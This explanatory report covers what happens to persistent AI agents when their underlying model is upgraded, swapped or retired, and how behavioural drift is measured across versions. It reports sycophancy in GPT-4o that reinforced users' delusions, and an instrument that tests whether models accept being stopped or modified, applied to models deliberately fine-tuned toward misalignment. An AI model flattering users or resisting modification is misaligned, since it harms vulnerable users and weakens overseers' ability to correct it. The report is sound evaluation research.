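# What Happens When the Model Under a Persistent AI Agent Is Replaced or Retired

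## What a persistent agent consists of, and how its model comes to change

A persistent AI agent is an AI system that keeps a role, a memory and standing tasks across many sessions. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, generates the agent's text and chooses its actions. The rest of the agent consists of files containing its name, instructions and notes, and software that passes those files to the model and carries out the chosen actions. Companies use such agents for jobs like checking invoices or answering customers, and individuals use them as assistants that read mail and keep a calendar.

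The files last as long as somebody keeps them, which is usually longer than a model stays available. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the date 29 September 2025 in its full name, and the company retired it from its own platforms fourteen months later, on 30 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. An agent meant to work for several years will therefore probably run on several models.

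### The parts of an agent

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as A = (M, Σ, P). M is the underlying model, which produces the agent's words and actions at a given time. Σ is the external state, meaning the persona description, standing rules and memory that the operator (the person or company running the agent) keeps outside the model so that the agent stays the same from day to day. P is the interaction protocol, which covers the wording of the task, the format of the prompt and the framing of the situation. A model swap replaces M with a new model M′ and leaves Σ and P unchanged, giving A′ = (M′, Σ, P).

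This notation has no letters for the harness and the tools. The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the text the model receives, runs the tools and starts scheduled work. The tools are whatever the agent can act with, such as a mailbox, a browser or a payments database. Since the harness produces much of P, a clean swap must also leave the harness and tools unchanged.

In practice, a swap often changes more than the model. Many harnesses set a "temperature", a number that controls how random the choice of words is. Anthropic returns an error for any non-default temperature on its Claude 4.7 and later models, so an operator moving up from an older Claude may have to edit the harness on the same day. If the agent then behaves differently, the new model is only one possible cause.

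OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects a language model to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, stores an agent's external state as a folder of plain text files. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, SOUL.md holds the persona, tone and boundaries, AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, and USER.md holds the user's preferences and current projects. The harness loads all three in every session. Memory consists of a log file for each day and a curated file, MEMORY.md, for lasting facts, decisions and short summaries. OpenClaw recommends loading MEMORY.md only in the owner's private session, which leaves the agent without its long-term memory in group chats.

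The default persona file, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, contains lines on having opinions, skipping stock pleasantries and keeping private matters out of shared channels. It also has a passage about continuity: "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files are your memory." This is roughly accurate, since the model retains nothing between sessions except what the harness or the model's own tool use loads back into its context.

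Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, in which a research group at Northeastern University describes the agents it runs, explains that the harness inserts some files automatically at every turn, while the model opens others as its first action because AGENTS.md instructs it to. OpenClaw's default AGENTS.md tells the model to read the persona, the user file, the notes from today and yesterday, and the long-term memory before responding. Loading memory therefore depends partly on the model following instructions. The same routine runs when nobody is talking to the agent, because the harness also starts the model for scheduled jobs and for a "heartbeat" about every half hour, when the agent can check mail or do maintenance.

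USER.md has its own limit of 4,000 characters. By default, OpenClaw cuts off each of the other files it inserts at 20,000 characters and limits their total to 60,000. Older daily logs stay on disk until the model searches for them, so an agent with years of notes works from a summary, two days of logs and whatever its current model looks up.

Nous Research's Hermes agent has the same kinds of files as OpenClaw. According to the company's *Which File Does What?*, the Hermes harness assembles them once, at the start of a session, so later edits to the persona have no effect until the next one.

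Agents of this kind write much of their own external state, which complicates the separation of M from Σ. The template invites the model to revise the persona file as it goes, and the model writes the daily logs and chooses what goes into long-term memory. After two years, a good part of Σ is text that earlier models chose and phrased. Kang and colleagues avoid this in their experiment by giving every model the same short persona and the same three made-up memories (in one, the agent declines a manager's request to skip a verification step). This keeps the comparison clean, but a working agent's files contain more history.

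### An expenses assistant

In an invented example, a company sets up an expenses assistant in December 2024, and staff send it their claims in the office chat. Under its two-page rules file, claims above €500 go to a manager, claims without a receipt go back to the claimant, and nobody can talk the assistant out of either rule. Its notes now cover two years, and one records that the Lisbon office's taxi firm issues receipts without a tax number and that the finance department accepts them anyway. Every Friday the assistant writes a report in a fixed layout, and on Monday a payroll program reads the report and pays people without any human looking at it first.

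In the notation, Σ is the persona, rules and notes, P includes the wording of the Friday job and the format of each claim, and M is the model the company rents. Suppose the company started on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic retired in October 2025. If it then moved to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it needed another model by the end of November 2026. The company would have been forced to change models twice in two years, in addition to any changes it chose to make.

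### What a model's name refers to

Whether an operator notices a model change depends partly on the model name in the agent's settings, which can be a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, such as OpenAI's `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07`. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a new version, such as OpenAI's `chat-latest`, which points to the model currently used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records four updates to `chat-latest` in 2026, on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. An agent set to `chat-latest` switched models each time without its operator changing the settings. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

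The name alone often doesn't show which kind it is. At Anthropic, `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version, but the convention changed with the 4.6 generation, and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a fixed snapshot. Anthropic calls the belief that undated names always move a common misconception, although in 2025 its *Models overview* described aliases that did move to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. Google has stable names, which "usually don't change", alongside preview, latest and experimental ones. Google's *Model versions* also describes "auto-updated" aliases, which switch to each new stable model.

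A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled image inputs. It kept the models' names and recommended that anyone sending images rerun their evaluations. This would have applied to anyone running an assistant that reads photographed receipts with either model.

Providers also name the stages of a model's life. A deprecated model still works, but it has an end date or the provider no longer recommends it. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic also uses "legacy" for a model that gets no more updates and may be deprecated later. OpenAI says "shutdown" where Anthropic and Google say "retired", but a program that still requests the old model gets much the same result. Anthropic and Google typically return a 404, the web's standard code for "not found".

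The effect of a model's retirement on its alias can confuse even professional developers. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer running the dated `gpt-5-mini` snapshot asked whether the undated alias would keep working after the snapshot was shut down. OpenAI lists both names under the same shutdown date, so the alias will stop working too.

### Six ways the model changes

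| Change | Who decides | Who learns of it | Can the old model return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned upgrade | The operator | Whoever the operator tells | Yes, while the provider still offers it |
| Cheaper substitute | The operator, often to cut a bill | Often nobody who uses the agent | Yes, while the provider still offers it |
| Moving alias | The provider | Readers of the provider's changelog | Only if the old snapshot has a name of its own that still works |
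| Automatic routing | The harness or provider, by preset rules | The user, if the software announces it | Usually, and often without anyone's help |
| Scheduled retirement | The provider | Developers, by email and on a web page | Rarely, and not through the standard service |
| Sudden loss of access | The provider, or whoever controls the account | The operator, late or from error messages | Only if access comes back |

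Even a planned upgrade, which seems the least disruptive of these changes, can take effect unevenly. In OpenClaw, the operator changes the main model by editing one setting, such as `anthropic/claude-opus-4-6`. Scheduled jobs and conversations that follow the default switch to the new model on their next run, according to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, but OpenClaw's *Models CLI* notes that conversations a user has pinned to a particular model keep it. For a while, the expenses assistant could answer one employee with the old model and another with the new one, using the same notes for both.

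Switching to a cheaper model can save a lot of money. At their release in September 2026, GPT-6 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10, a twentieth as much. Kang and colleagues count swaps to cut costs, along with upgrades and deprecations, as routine events for a deployed agent. By default, OpenClaw sends small chores, such as writing a title for a conversation, to a cheaper "utility" model if the provider has one, so M is already more than one model in many agents.

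Automatic routing can also change the model that does the main work. An OpenClaw operator can list fallback models, which the harness tries in order if the primary one fails. The harness keeps testing the primary model, returns to it when it recovers, and announces each switch once. If a user has picked a model by hand for a conversation, the harness shows an error instead of substituting another. Scheduled jobs use the fallback models unless the operator has turned fallbacks off. A fallback model might therefore write the Friday report, which is the only part of the assistant's work that no person reads.

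OpenClaw advises starting a new session for a planned change of model, because switching mid-session can reduce continuity. The transcript carries over, but the next model may have a smaller context window or handle tools differently, and the earlier model's reasoning may be lost. For example, a session that switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to another model continues without the thinking that Claude Fable 5.1 had retained.

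Providers warn operators before a scheduled retirement, but the amount of notice varies by provider and type of model. Anthropic emails customers who actively use the model through its own API, and tells those on cloud platforms to check the platform's retirement dates rather than rely on an email. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for some of the Claude models they host, so a model can be retired on one platform and still available on another. The employees who file claims with the expenses assistant aren't the provider's customers, so they hear about a retirement only if their company tells them. A company that has trained its own variant of an OpenAI model loses that variant when the base model is shut down, though OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a shutdown.

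A sudden loss of access leaves operators little or no time to prepare, as some OpenClaw users found in April 2026. The provider may have changed its terms, closed an account or had a safety concern; OpenAI makes exceptions to its notice periods for safety and compliance. The old model may still be running for other customers. Operators who run an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on their own machines are largely safe from both sudden loss of access and retirement, but they have to pay for the machines.

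### Why providers retire models at all

A model takes up hardware for as long as it is offered, even if few people use it. Its parameters have to stay in the memory of specialised chips, with spare capacity for busy hours, and engineers have to keep it working as the systems around it change. Each older model a provider keeps adds to the cost of serving, while most customers move to newer ones.

The providers' explanations mostly fit this. Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new releases, and concedes that this hurts users who value a specific model and researchers who need one for comparison. In September 2026 Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users, also to maintain capacity, but said the models were not deprecated. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists different reasons for a batch of retirements announced in April 2026, namely reliability and making it easier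 for developers to choose the right model. None of these notices includes a cost figure, so outsiders can't judge how expensive it would be to keep an old model running for the people who depend on it.

The company with the expenses assistant has to change models regardless. It can pick one with excellent test scores, and may even find that the rules and notes improve the new model's work. Kang and colleagues point out that the agent's behaviour can still fail to carry over even when both are true. After the swap, staff see the same name in the chat window, and the agent has the same rules and two years of notes. In what respects is it still the same agent?

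## Behavioural drift: what counts as a change and how it is measured

An operator can partly answer that question by giving an agent the same requests before and after a swap and counting how often it acts differently. However, an agent whose model hasn't changed also acts differently from one run to the next, because the model picks its words partly at random. This variation is called replication variance, and behavioural drift is a change in the agent's conduct larger than that. If the expenses assistant sends back a valid claim the morning after a swap, that isn't yet evidence of drift, since the old model might have done the same.

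### A statistic for drift

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a proposal for evaluating deployed language-model systems, give a simple statistic for comparing two versions of a system. Applied to a model swap, it is

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request from a fixed set, and g(x) is the outcome a version of the agent chooses, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. In practice, D is the share of the set on which the two versions choose differently. For the expenses assistant, the outcomes are approving a claim, sending it to a manager and returning it to the claimant. The company should record what the assistant did with each claim, not what it said it would do, because an agent can state a rule and then break it (the say-do gap).

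Suppose the company keeps 500 old claims as its fixed set. After the swap, the assistant decides 30 of them (6%) differently from the old model's first run. The company then reruns the old model on the same claims, and 20 decisions (4%) differ from that first run. Run-to-run variation could therefore account for most of the apparent change.

With only 500 claims, the company can't tell whether the remaining 2 points are drift. If the two rates are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly −0.7 to +4.7, which includes both no drift and a gap twice as large as the one observed. The company would need about 1,900 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points.

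The size of the gap also depends on how consistent the new model is. Take the simple case of two outcomes, approve or don't. Suppose the old model approves a certain claim with probability p and the new one with probability q. Two runs of the old model disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two runs of the new model with probability 2q(1 − q), and one run of each with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates from the rate between models gives

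p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

Averaged over all the claims, this excess is the mean squared change in the probability of approval. To calculate it, the company also has to run the new model twice. If the new model also disagrees with itself on 4% of claims, the excess is 2 points. If the new model never disagrees with itself, the average rerun rate is 2% and the excess is 4 points.

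An excess of 2 points could come from 2% of claims that went from certain approval to certain refusal, which would suggest that the new model interprets some rule differently. It could also come from 8% of claims whose chance of approval moved by 50 points. The company can distinguish these cases by running each disputed claim ten times on both models.

None of this shows whether the new model is worse. Abbas and colleagues note that an update may improve outcomes, and they use D to find the requests that somebody should inspect. D also gives a €12 sandwich the same weight as a €4,000 flight, and it misses changes to a reply's content that don't alter the type of outcome. If the assistant approves the same claims as before but moves a column in its Friday report, D is zero and the payroll program may still fail. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring correctness separately and running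 a fresh set of requests alongside the fixed one after each update.

### Causes other than a new model

Even a D well above the rerun rate doesn't identify the cause. For instance, an agent's behaviour can change within one conversation while the model's parameters stay fixed, because each turn adds to the text the model receives.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026) observed this in 20-turn conversations. They had another model, Kimi K2, play a trusting user who brought up delusions, conspiracy theories or half-formed ideas. Two research assistants marked each reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or referring the user to outside help, and four bad ones, such as sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) or reinforcing a delusion, and scored each instance from 1 to 3.

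In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to outside help at similar rates over a whole conversation, but GPT-4o did so most often at turn 4 and less and less afterwards, while GPT-5 did so most often near the end. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o had calmed the user for about five turns and then, around turn 7, "switched and started to escalate rapidly".

OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to another model, so the app isn't a perfect test of a single model. The API, the interface for programmers, showed no sign of such routing, and a research assistant noticed GPT-5 changing course during conversations there too. A fair comparison therefore puts both models at the same point in a conversation. If an operator starts a fresh session for the new model, as OpenClaw advises, and compares it with the old model at the end of a long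 session, the result will mix the effect of changing models with the effect of conversation length.

Faults in the systems that run a model can also look like drift. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes a routing error that began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A change in how the company distributed traffic began to increase that share on 29 August, and it peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August, according to InfoQ (2025). An operator testing Sonnet 4 that day could have measured substantial drift even though the model itself had not changed. Meanwhile, a misconfiguration corrupted some output from Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and a compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Many users had problems while others saw normal performance, and their contradictory reports made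 the faults harder to diagnose.

In April 2026, Anthropic again attributed complaints to "specific technical causes", this time about its coding agent Claude Code, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The software between the user and the model can have an even larger effect. GPT-4o's bad behaviours averaged 12.70 per turn through the API and 7.40 in the ChatGPT app, by the human graders' scores. Its score for referring people to help was 0.02 through the API and 0.81 in the app. Kirgis and colleagues assumed from OpenAI's documentation that both used the same base model. If so, the app's instructions, filters and routing accounted for the difference, and moving an agent to another harness could change its behaviour by as much even if the model stays the same.

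Finally, the requests can change. If the company's staff start filing more hotel bills over €500 after a sales conference, the assistant will send more claims to managers even though its rules and model are the same. Kirgis and colleagues' results also varied with the topic. In the app, GPT-4o scored higher for bad behaviour than for good in all five conversations about conspiracies, but higher for good behaviour in three of the five about mania or psychosis. An average over live traffic would therefore move whenever the mix of topics changed. Using a fixed set of requests removes this problem.

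People's expectations also change. In July 2023, the software developer Simon Willison doubted claims that GPT-4 was getting worse and thought it more likely that users were noticing flaws now that the novelty had worn off (Willison, 2023). He also complained that developers could not check such claims because they were building on a platform that changed every few months without release notes.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

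Willison was commenting on a study that had just put some numbers to those complaints. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI still offered all four snapshots, so the researchers could ask the old and new versions the same questions. They set the temperature to 0.1 to reduce randomness. Their "mismatch" measure is essentially D applied to final answers, ignoring differences in wording and intermediate steps.

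The clearest evidence of drift came from 1,506 survey questions about people's opinions. GPT-3.5 answered almost all of them in both March and June, but 27% of its answers changed. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so variation between runs can't account for the 27% change. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in March but only 22.1% in June, often saying instead that it had no personal opinions.

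On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. These figures imply that between 4.2% and 8.2% of all questions were negative flips, meaning that the answer went from right to wrong. The study doesn't report how often exam answers change when the same version is rerun, so some of these changes may be replication variance.

The result that drew the most attention was about prime numbers. Chen and colleagues asked the models whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. Between the March and June versions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four. Its March version typically worked through possible divisors, while its June version mostly just answered "No". Without the instruction to think step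 by step, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the drop came from the June version skipping the working.

Some news reports declared that ChatGPT was becoming stupider. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that readers were confusing capability with behaviour, since a model that can do something may not do it in response to a particular prompt. They also found a flaw in the test: the first version of the study used only prime numbers, as TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) explains. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite". The decline disappeared when they tried 500 composite numbers.

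The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised test, made up of half primes and half composites. Always giving the same answer would score 50% on this test, which fits the June result but not the March one. Chen and colleagues found that the March version classified most numbers of both kinds correctly. The objection was right about the original test, but GPT-4's behaviour did change on the revised one. Neither test shows that GPT-4 had lost the ability to identify primes, and Narayanan and Kapoor later summarised the problem as a need for slightly different prompts to bring that ability out.

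GPT-4's code improved between the March and June versions, but fewer of its replies could be run as delivered. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of replies that ran unedited and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, although the instructions asked for code only. With the extra text removed, 70% of its programs passed, against 52% in March. A company feeding the June version's replies straight into another program would still have had an outage. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were improving or deteriorating.

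An update can also fix this kind of fault. In a test where software used GPT-4 to look things up in Wikipedia, exact matches with the correct answer rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. The March version had sometimes found the answer but given it in a format the software couldn't read.

Tu and colleagues had already begun tracking ChatGPT over time in *ChatLog* (2023). Its score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April, which they thought might be due to a version update. Its score on emotion recognition rose from 24.90% in June to 28.88% in July, then fell to 25.10% by September. This rise and fall of about four points could reflect two updates or ordinary noise, and repeating the test within the same week would help to distinguish them.

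### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began rolling the update back on 28 April. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch, all under the same name.

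Counting outcome types, such as answers and refusals, would probably have missed most of this change. After the update, ChatGPT could still answer the same questions and refuse the same requests, but with more flattering answers. To catch that kind of drift, a tester has to score the content of replies for the specific trait.

OpenAI had intended to make GPT-4o's default personality more intuitive and effective. It trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked one reply, but it is poor evidence about whether weeks of agreement are good for that person.

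Before the release, some expert testers said that the model seemed "slightly off", but OpenAI went ahead anyway, as Emma Roth reported in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*. Such an impression is easy to overrule when no agreed measure supports it. OpenAI concluded that it should test for behavioural problems as it would for any safety risk, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). This conclusion implies that it had given them less weight until then. OpenAI also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it trains on.

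### One API name, two months apart

Later that year, Kirgis and colleagues found a large change that wasn't tied to any announcement. In early October 2025 they tested GPT-5 through the API as `gpt-5-chat-latest`, an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using. They compared the results with a mid-August test, run shortly after GPT-5's launch, from SpiralBench, an automated benchmark by their co-author Sam Paech. SpiralBench has 30 opening prompts, and they included only the 14 that they had used in their own test.

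In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By October the ratio had reversed and was of the same order. Both ratios come from grading by a fixed snapshot of GPT-5. Human graders also scored good behaviour well above bad in October, at 5.05 per turn against 1.95, though their ratio was less lopsided.

GPT-4o's scores under its own alias were about the same in August and October. This makes the result more convincing, because a change in the simulated user or the grading between those months would probably have moved GPT-4o's scores too.

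The test still has weaknesses. The researchers ran only one conversation per prompt, and the simulated user reacts to each reply, so a small early difference can grow over 20 turns. They didn't run the August test twice that month, so they couldn't measure how far two runs of an unchanged GPT-5 can diverge. They also couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed the model's parameters or another part of the system. A tenfold imbalance that reverses is unlikely to be noise, but 14 conversations are too few to estimate its size precisely.

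Kirgis and colleagues conclude that attention to benchmarking AI models for safety is "practically for naught" if the deployed system can change the next day. That is too strong for a developer who can select a dated snapshot and retest before moving to a new one. It applies much better to people who use the ChatGPT app, since OpenAI decides which snapshot they get.

### An instrument with a stated precision

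In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026), Jerry Kaplan, an adjunct lecturer at Stanford, points out that none of these studies of deployed models states how small a change it could have detected. His own method uses a set of test questions to measure a disposition, which he defines as a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, such as refusing dangerous requests.

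His set has 30 questions on self-interest (whether the model declines resources or access beyond what its task needs) and 30 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified. He asks each of these 60 questions in six wordings. Another 35 questions are harmful requests that the model should refuse. A separate language model classifies the answers. An answer counts as aligned if the tested model declined, accepted or refused as it should, and drift is the difference between two versions in the share of aligned answers.

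Unlike D, Kaplan's measure has a direction, so it shows whether a model has become more or less aligned. For an unchanged model, the difference between two samples should average zero on Kaplan's measure, while D equals the rerun rate. But changes in opposite directions cancel out in Kaplan's measure. If the expenses assistant approves 15 claims it used to refuse and refuses 15 it used to approve, its approval rate stays the same while D is 6%.

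Kaplan first checked the method on unchanged models by running 40 model configurations through the questions twice and comparing each configuration's two runs. On self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. He then calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors (the estimate of 1,900 expense claims uses the same rule). With 30 questions, this was about 3 percentage points for a model that almost always gave the aligned answer on self-interest, and 6.5 to 11 points for less consistent models. Halving the smallest detectable drift would take four times as many questions. A better classifier would barely help, because most of the noise comes from the tested models.

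Rare failures are much harder to measure. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. If the expenses assistant approved a fraudulent claim that rarely, the company's 500 test claims would be far too few to show that the rate had doubled.

To test the method on real drift, Kaplan caused it in two small open-weight models by fine-tuning them (training them further) on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers, and he tested it with this setting on and off. The table shows the percentage-point change in aligned answers on self-interest, compared with the same model fine-tuned on correct advice.

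| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

When 75% of the training answers were harmful, Qwen with reasoning on was indistinguishable from the version trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same fine-tuned model gave aligned answers 30 percentage points less often. In another experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four-fifths of the drift at the same share of harmful answers. Kaplan suggests that the fine-tuning, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, or that reasoning restores the effect of its earlier safety training. He didn't test either explanation directly.

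An operator who turns reasoning down to save money can therefore expose drift that an earlier test missed. The company with the expenses assistant should test a new model at the reasoning setting it plans to use, and test again if that setting changes.

A single overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run across seven dispositions, the fully harmful version of Qwen scored 2.6 points lower overall, which was within the noise, but its score on self-interest dropped by about 18 points. Serving hardware adds error too. The unmodified Qwen's score differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, as much as the smallest drift the test could detect.

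Kaplan argues that the classifier needn't be more capable than the model it grades, because its biases cancel out when it grades both versions the same way. That holds only if the classifier stays the same. An operator who uses a language model as the judge should therefore choose a dated snapshot, since an alias that switches to a different model could make an unchanged agent appear to drift.

The largest gap in the evidence is in ordinary updates and swaps. In his main experiments, Kaplan gave chat questions that looked like tests to two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters that he had deliberately altered. He did not test a provider's update or a working agent with a persona file and years of notes, so the precision he reports may not hold for either.

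## Whether instructions and a persona file keep an agent the same

Operators often assume that an agent stays the same in every respect that matters when its model is replaced. On this view, the agent's identity lies in its external state, meaning its persona, rules and memory, which a model swap leaves unchanged. Kang and colleagues set out to test this assumption.

The design of some agent software encourages the view that instructions and a persona file keep an agent the same. United Nations University's *The lobster in the machine* lists "the right to swap out any component" of OpenClaw, including the model, as part of the project's philosophy.

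### The case for locating an agent in its files

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, defend the first step in detail. They argue that a persistent agent consists of its installed identity, its memory (including unfinished work) and its "body", meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies. They treat the model, the harness and the host computer as replaceable parts that run the agent.

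Zhao and Zhao don't define an agent by its behaviour, because two copies can behave alike. Suppose somebody copies the expenses assistant's folder to a second server and starts it with the same model. Both copies have the same name and notes and would decide claims in much the same way, but only one should send a report to payroll, and their behaviour doesn't show which. Zhao and Zhao therefore require a traceable history of the files and a rule about who may continue the work. When an agent moves, their procedure stops the old copy, saves and checks its state, and gives only the new copy authority to act.

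They tried this with their own software, Enoch. One working agent moved to a new host, from OpenAI's Codex to Claude, and from one chat service to another. It kept its identity, memory, code version and task numbers. In five more trials, a task went from Codex to another system, Muse, and back. Each trial succeeded on the first attempt.

Zhao and Zhao say that these results do not establish behavioural equivalence. They defend only continuity of records and authority, which is useful when someone asks which assistant approved a claim in 2025. This is not enough to support the operator's conclusion, which is about how the assistant will treat the next claim.

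### Whether the files reach the model

The second step of the argument says that the files are unchanged. That can be true on disk while the model receives something else.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) examines an agent that stopped answering as its persona even though its model had not changed. The agent, called Paul, ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and a customised OpenClaw. In February 2026, after a run of heartbeat checks, it replied to an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. It also claimed that it couldn't send messages on Discord, the chat service the user was using to write to it.

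Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had crowded out the persona. He ran 46 tests, including a replay of the original incident, with the persona always in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation). None of them failed. The fault was in the harness, which supplied the persona when it started a session but left it out when it resumed one. In one logged session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the conversation history stayed intact.

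When he reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong, compared with none of the 20 in which the harness sent the persona every time. A single heartbeat was enough to make a session go wrong. However, when a session opened with a conversation between Paul and a person instead of a heartbeat, the agent kept speaking as Paul in all 20 tests, even without the persona in its system prompt.

Contradicting the agent, as the user had done in February, restored normal conversation in 13 of the 37 failed sessions, but the recovery could be superficial. In a follow-up, only one of 18 agents that appeared to have recovered still identified as Paul when asked "who am I talking to right now?", compared with all 17 control agents. Fraile Navarro chose this scoring method after his coders disagreed about some replies, but his original method gave a similar result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17).

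OpenClaw now resends the persona on every turn by default, though the old behaviour is still available as a legacy mode. An operator who notices a new personality after a model swap should first check that the persona reached the model.

The harness can also add its own instructions. OpenClaw's *OpenAI advanced configuration* describes prompt text that the harness adds for GPT-5 and GPT-6 models. According to *OpenAI*, OpenClaw's guide to that company's models, a default overlay keeps the assistant "warm, collaborative, concise, direct" and permits an occasional emoji. An owner who moves from Claude to a GPT model can therefore keep SOUL.md word for word and still change the model's instructions about how to behave, so that in Kang and colleagues' notation, P changes along with M.

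Even when a model is given a persona, it may not use all of it. Zhao and Zhao's *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) gave 16 invented identities, each with a "parent" agent from which it descended, to three OpenAI models, making 48 agents. All 48 named the parent when asked directly. When asked for four sentences on who they were, where they came from, what they were for and how they addressed their collaborator, only one named the parent and only 14 gave their own name. That question didn't mention a parent, so leaving it out was hardly an error. When the researchers specified the details they wanted, the number of agents including all three key identifiers rose from none of eight to seven of eight. The study didn't move any agent from one model to another, but it suggests that asking a new model about its persona file is a poor test of whether it has taken on the role.

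### One persona on three models

Kang and colleagues removed most of these complications by giving the same persona and memories to three open-weight models, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They then compared what the models did when someone pressed them to break a rule.

The researchers took their test cases from PACT, a benchmark of workplace compliance problems, using one scenario from each of 12 regulated domains. Each scenario had four versions: no added pressure, an urgent deadline, a manager insisting, and an argument that the rule wasn't legitimate. Each version appeared twice, once with the rules alone and once with the rules and an explicit order to comply, which made 96 items.

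Every model was tested on every item under four conditions. In the baseline condition, it had the persona and memories. The reload condition repeated the baseline in a fresh session to measure replication variance. The "naked" condition left out the persona and memories, and the "anchored" condition added a note telling the agent that its identity had not changed. The total was 3 models × 4 conditions × 96 items × 5 runs per item = 5,760 runs.

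Each run had three turns. The researchers first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then presented the scenario with a list of possible actions, and finally challenged whatever the agent chose. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the opening pledge from 1 to 5 and compared the chosen actions with the benchmark's answer key. The table shows results after the final challenge. Effects are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

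| Model | Compliance with persona and memories | Change on reload | Effect of persona and memories | Effect of the identity note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 97.1% | −0.8 | +5.8 (+3.3 to +8.7) | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.7) |
| DeepSeek | 94.5% | +0.2 | +1.2 (−2.1 to +4.8) | −0.6 (−3.5 to +2.1) |
| GLM | 93.8% | −0.5 | −0.2 (−2.9 to +2.3) | +1.5 (−1.3 to +4.3) |

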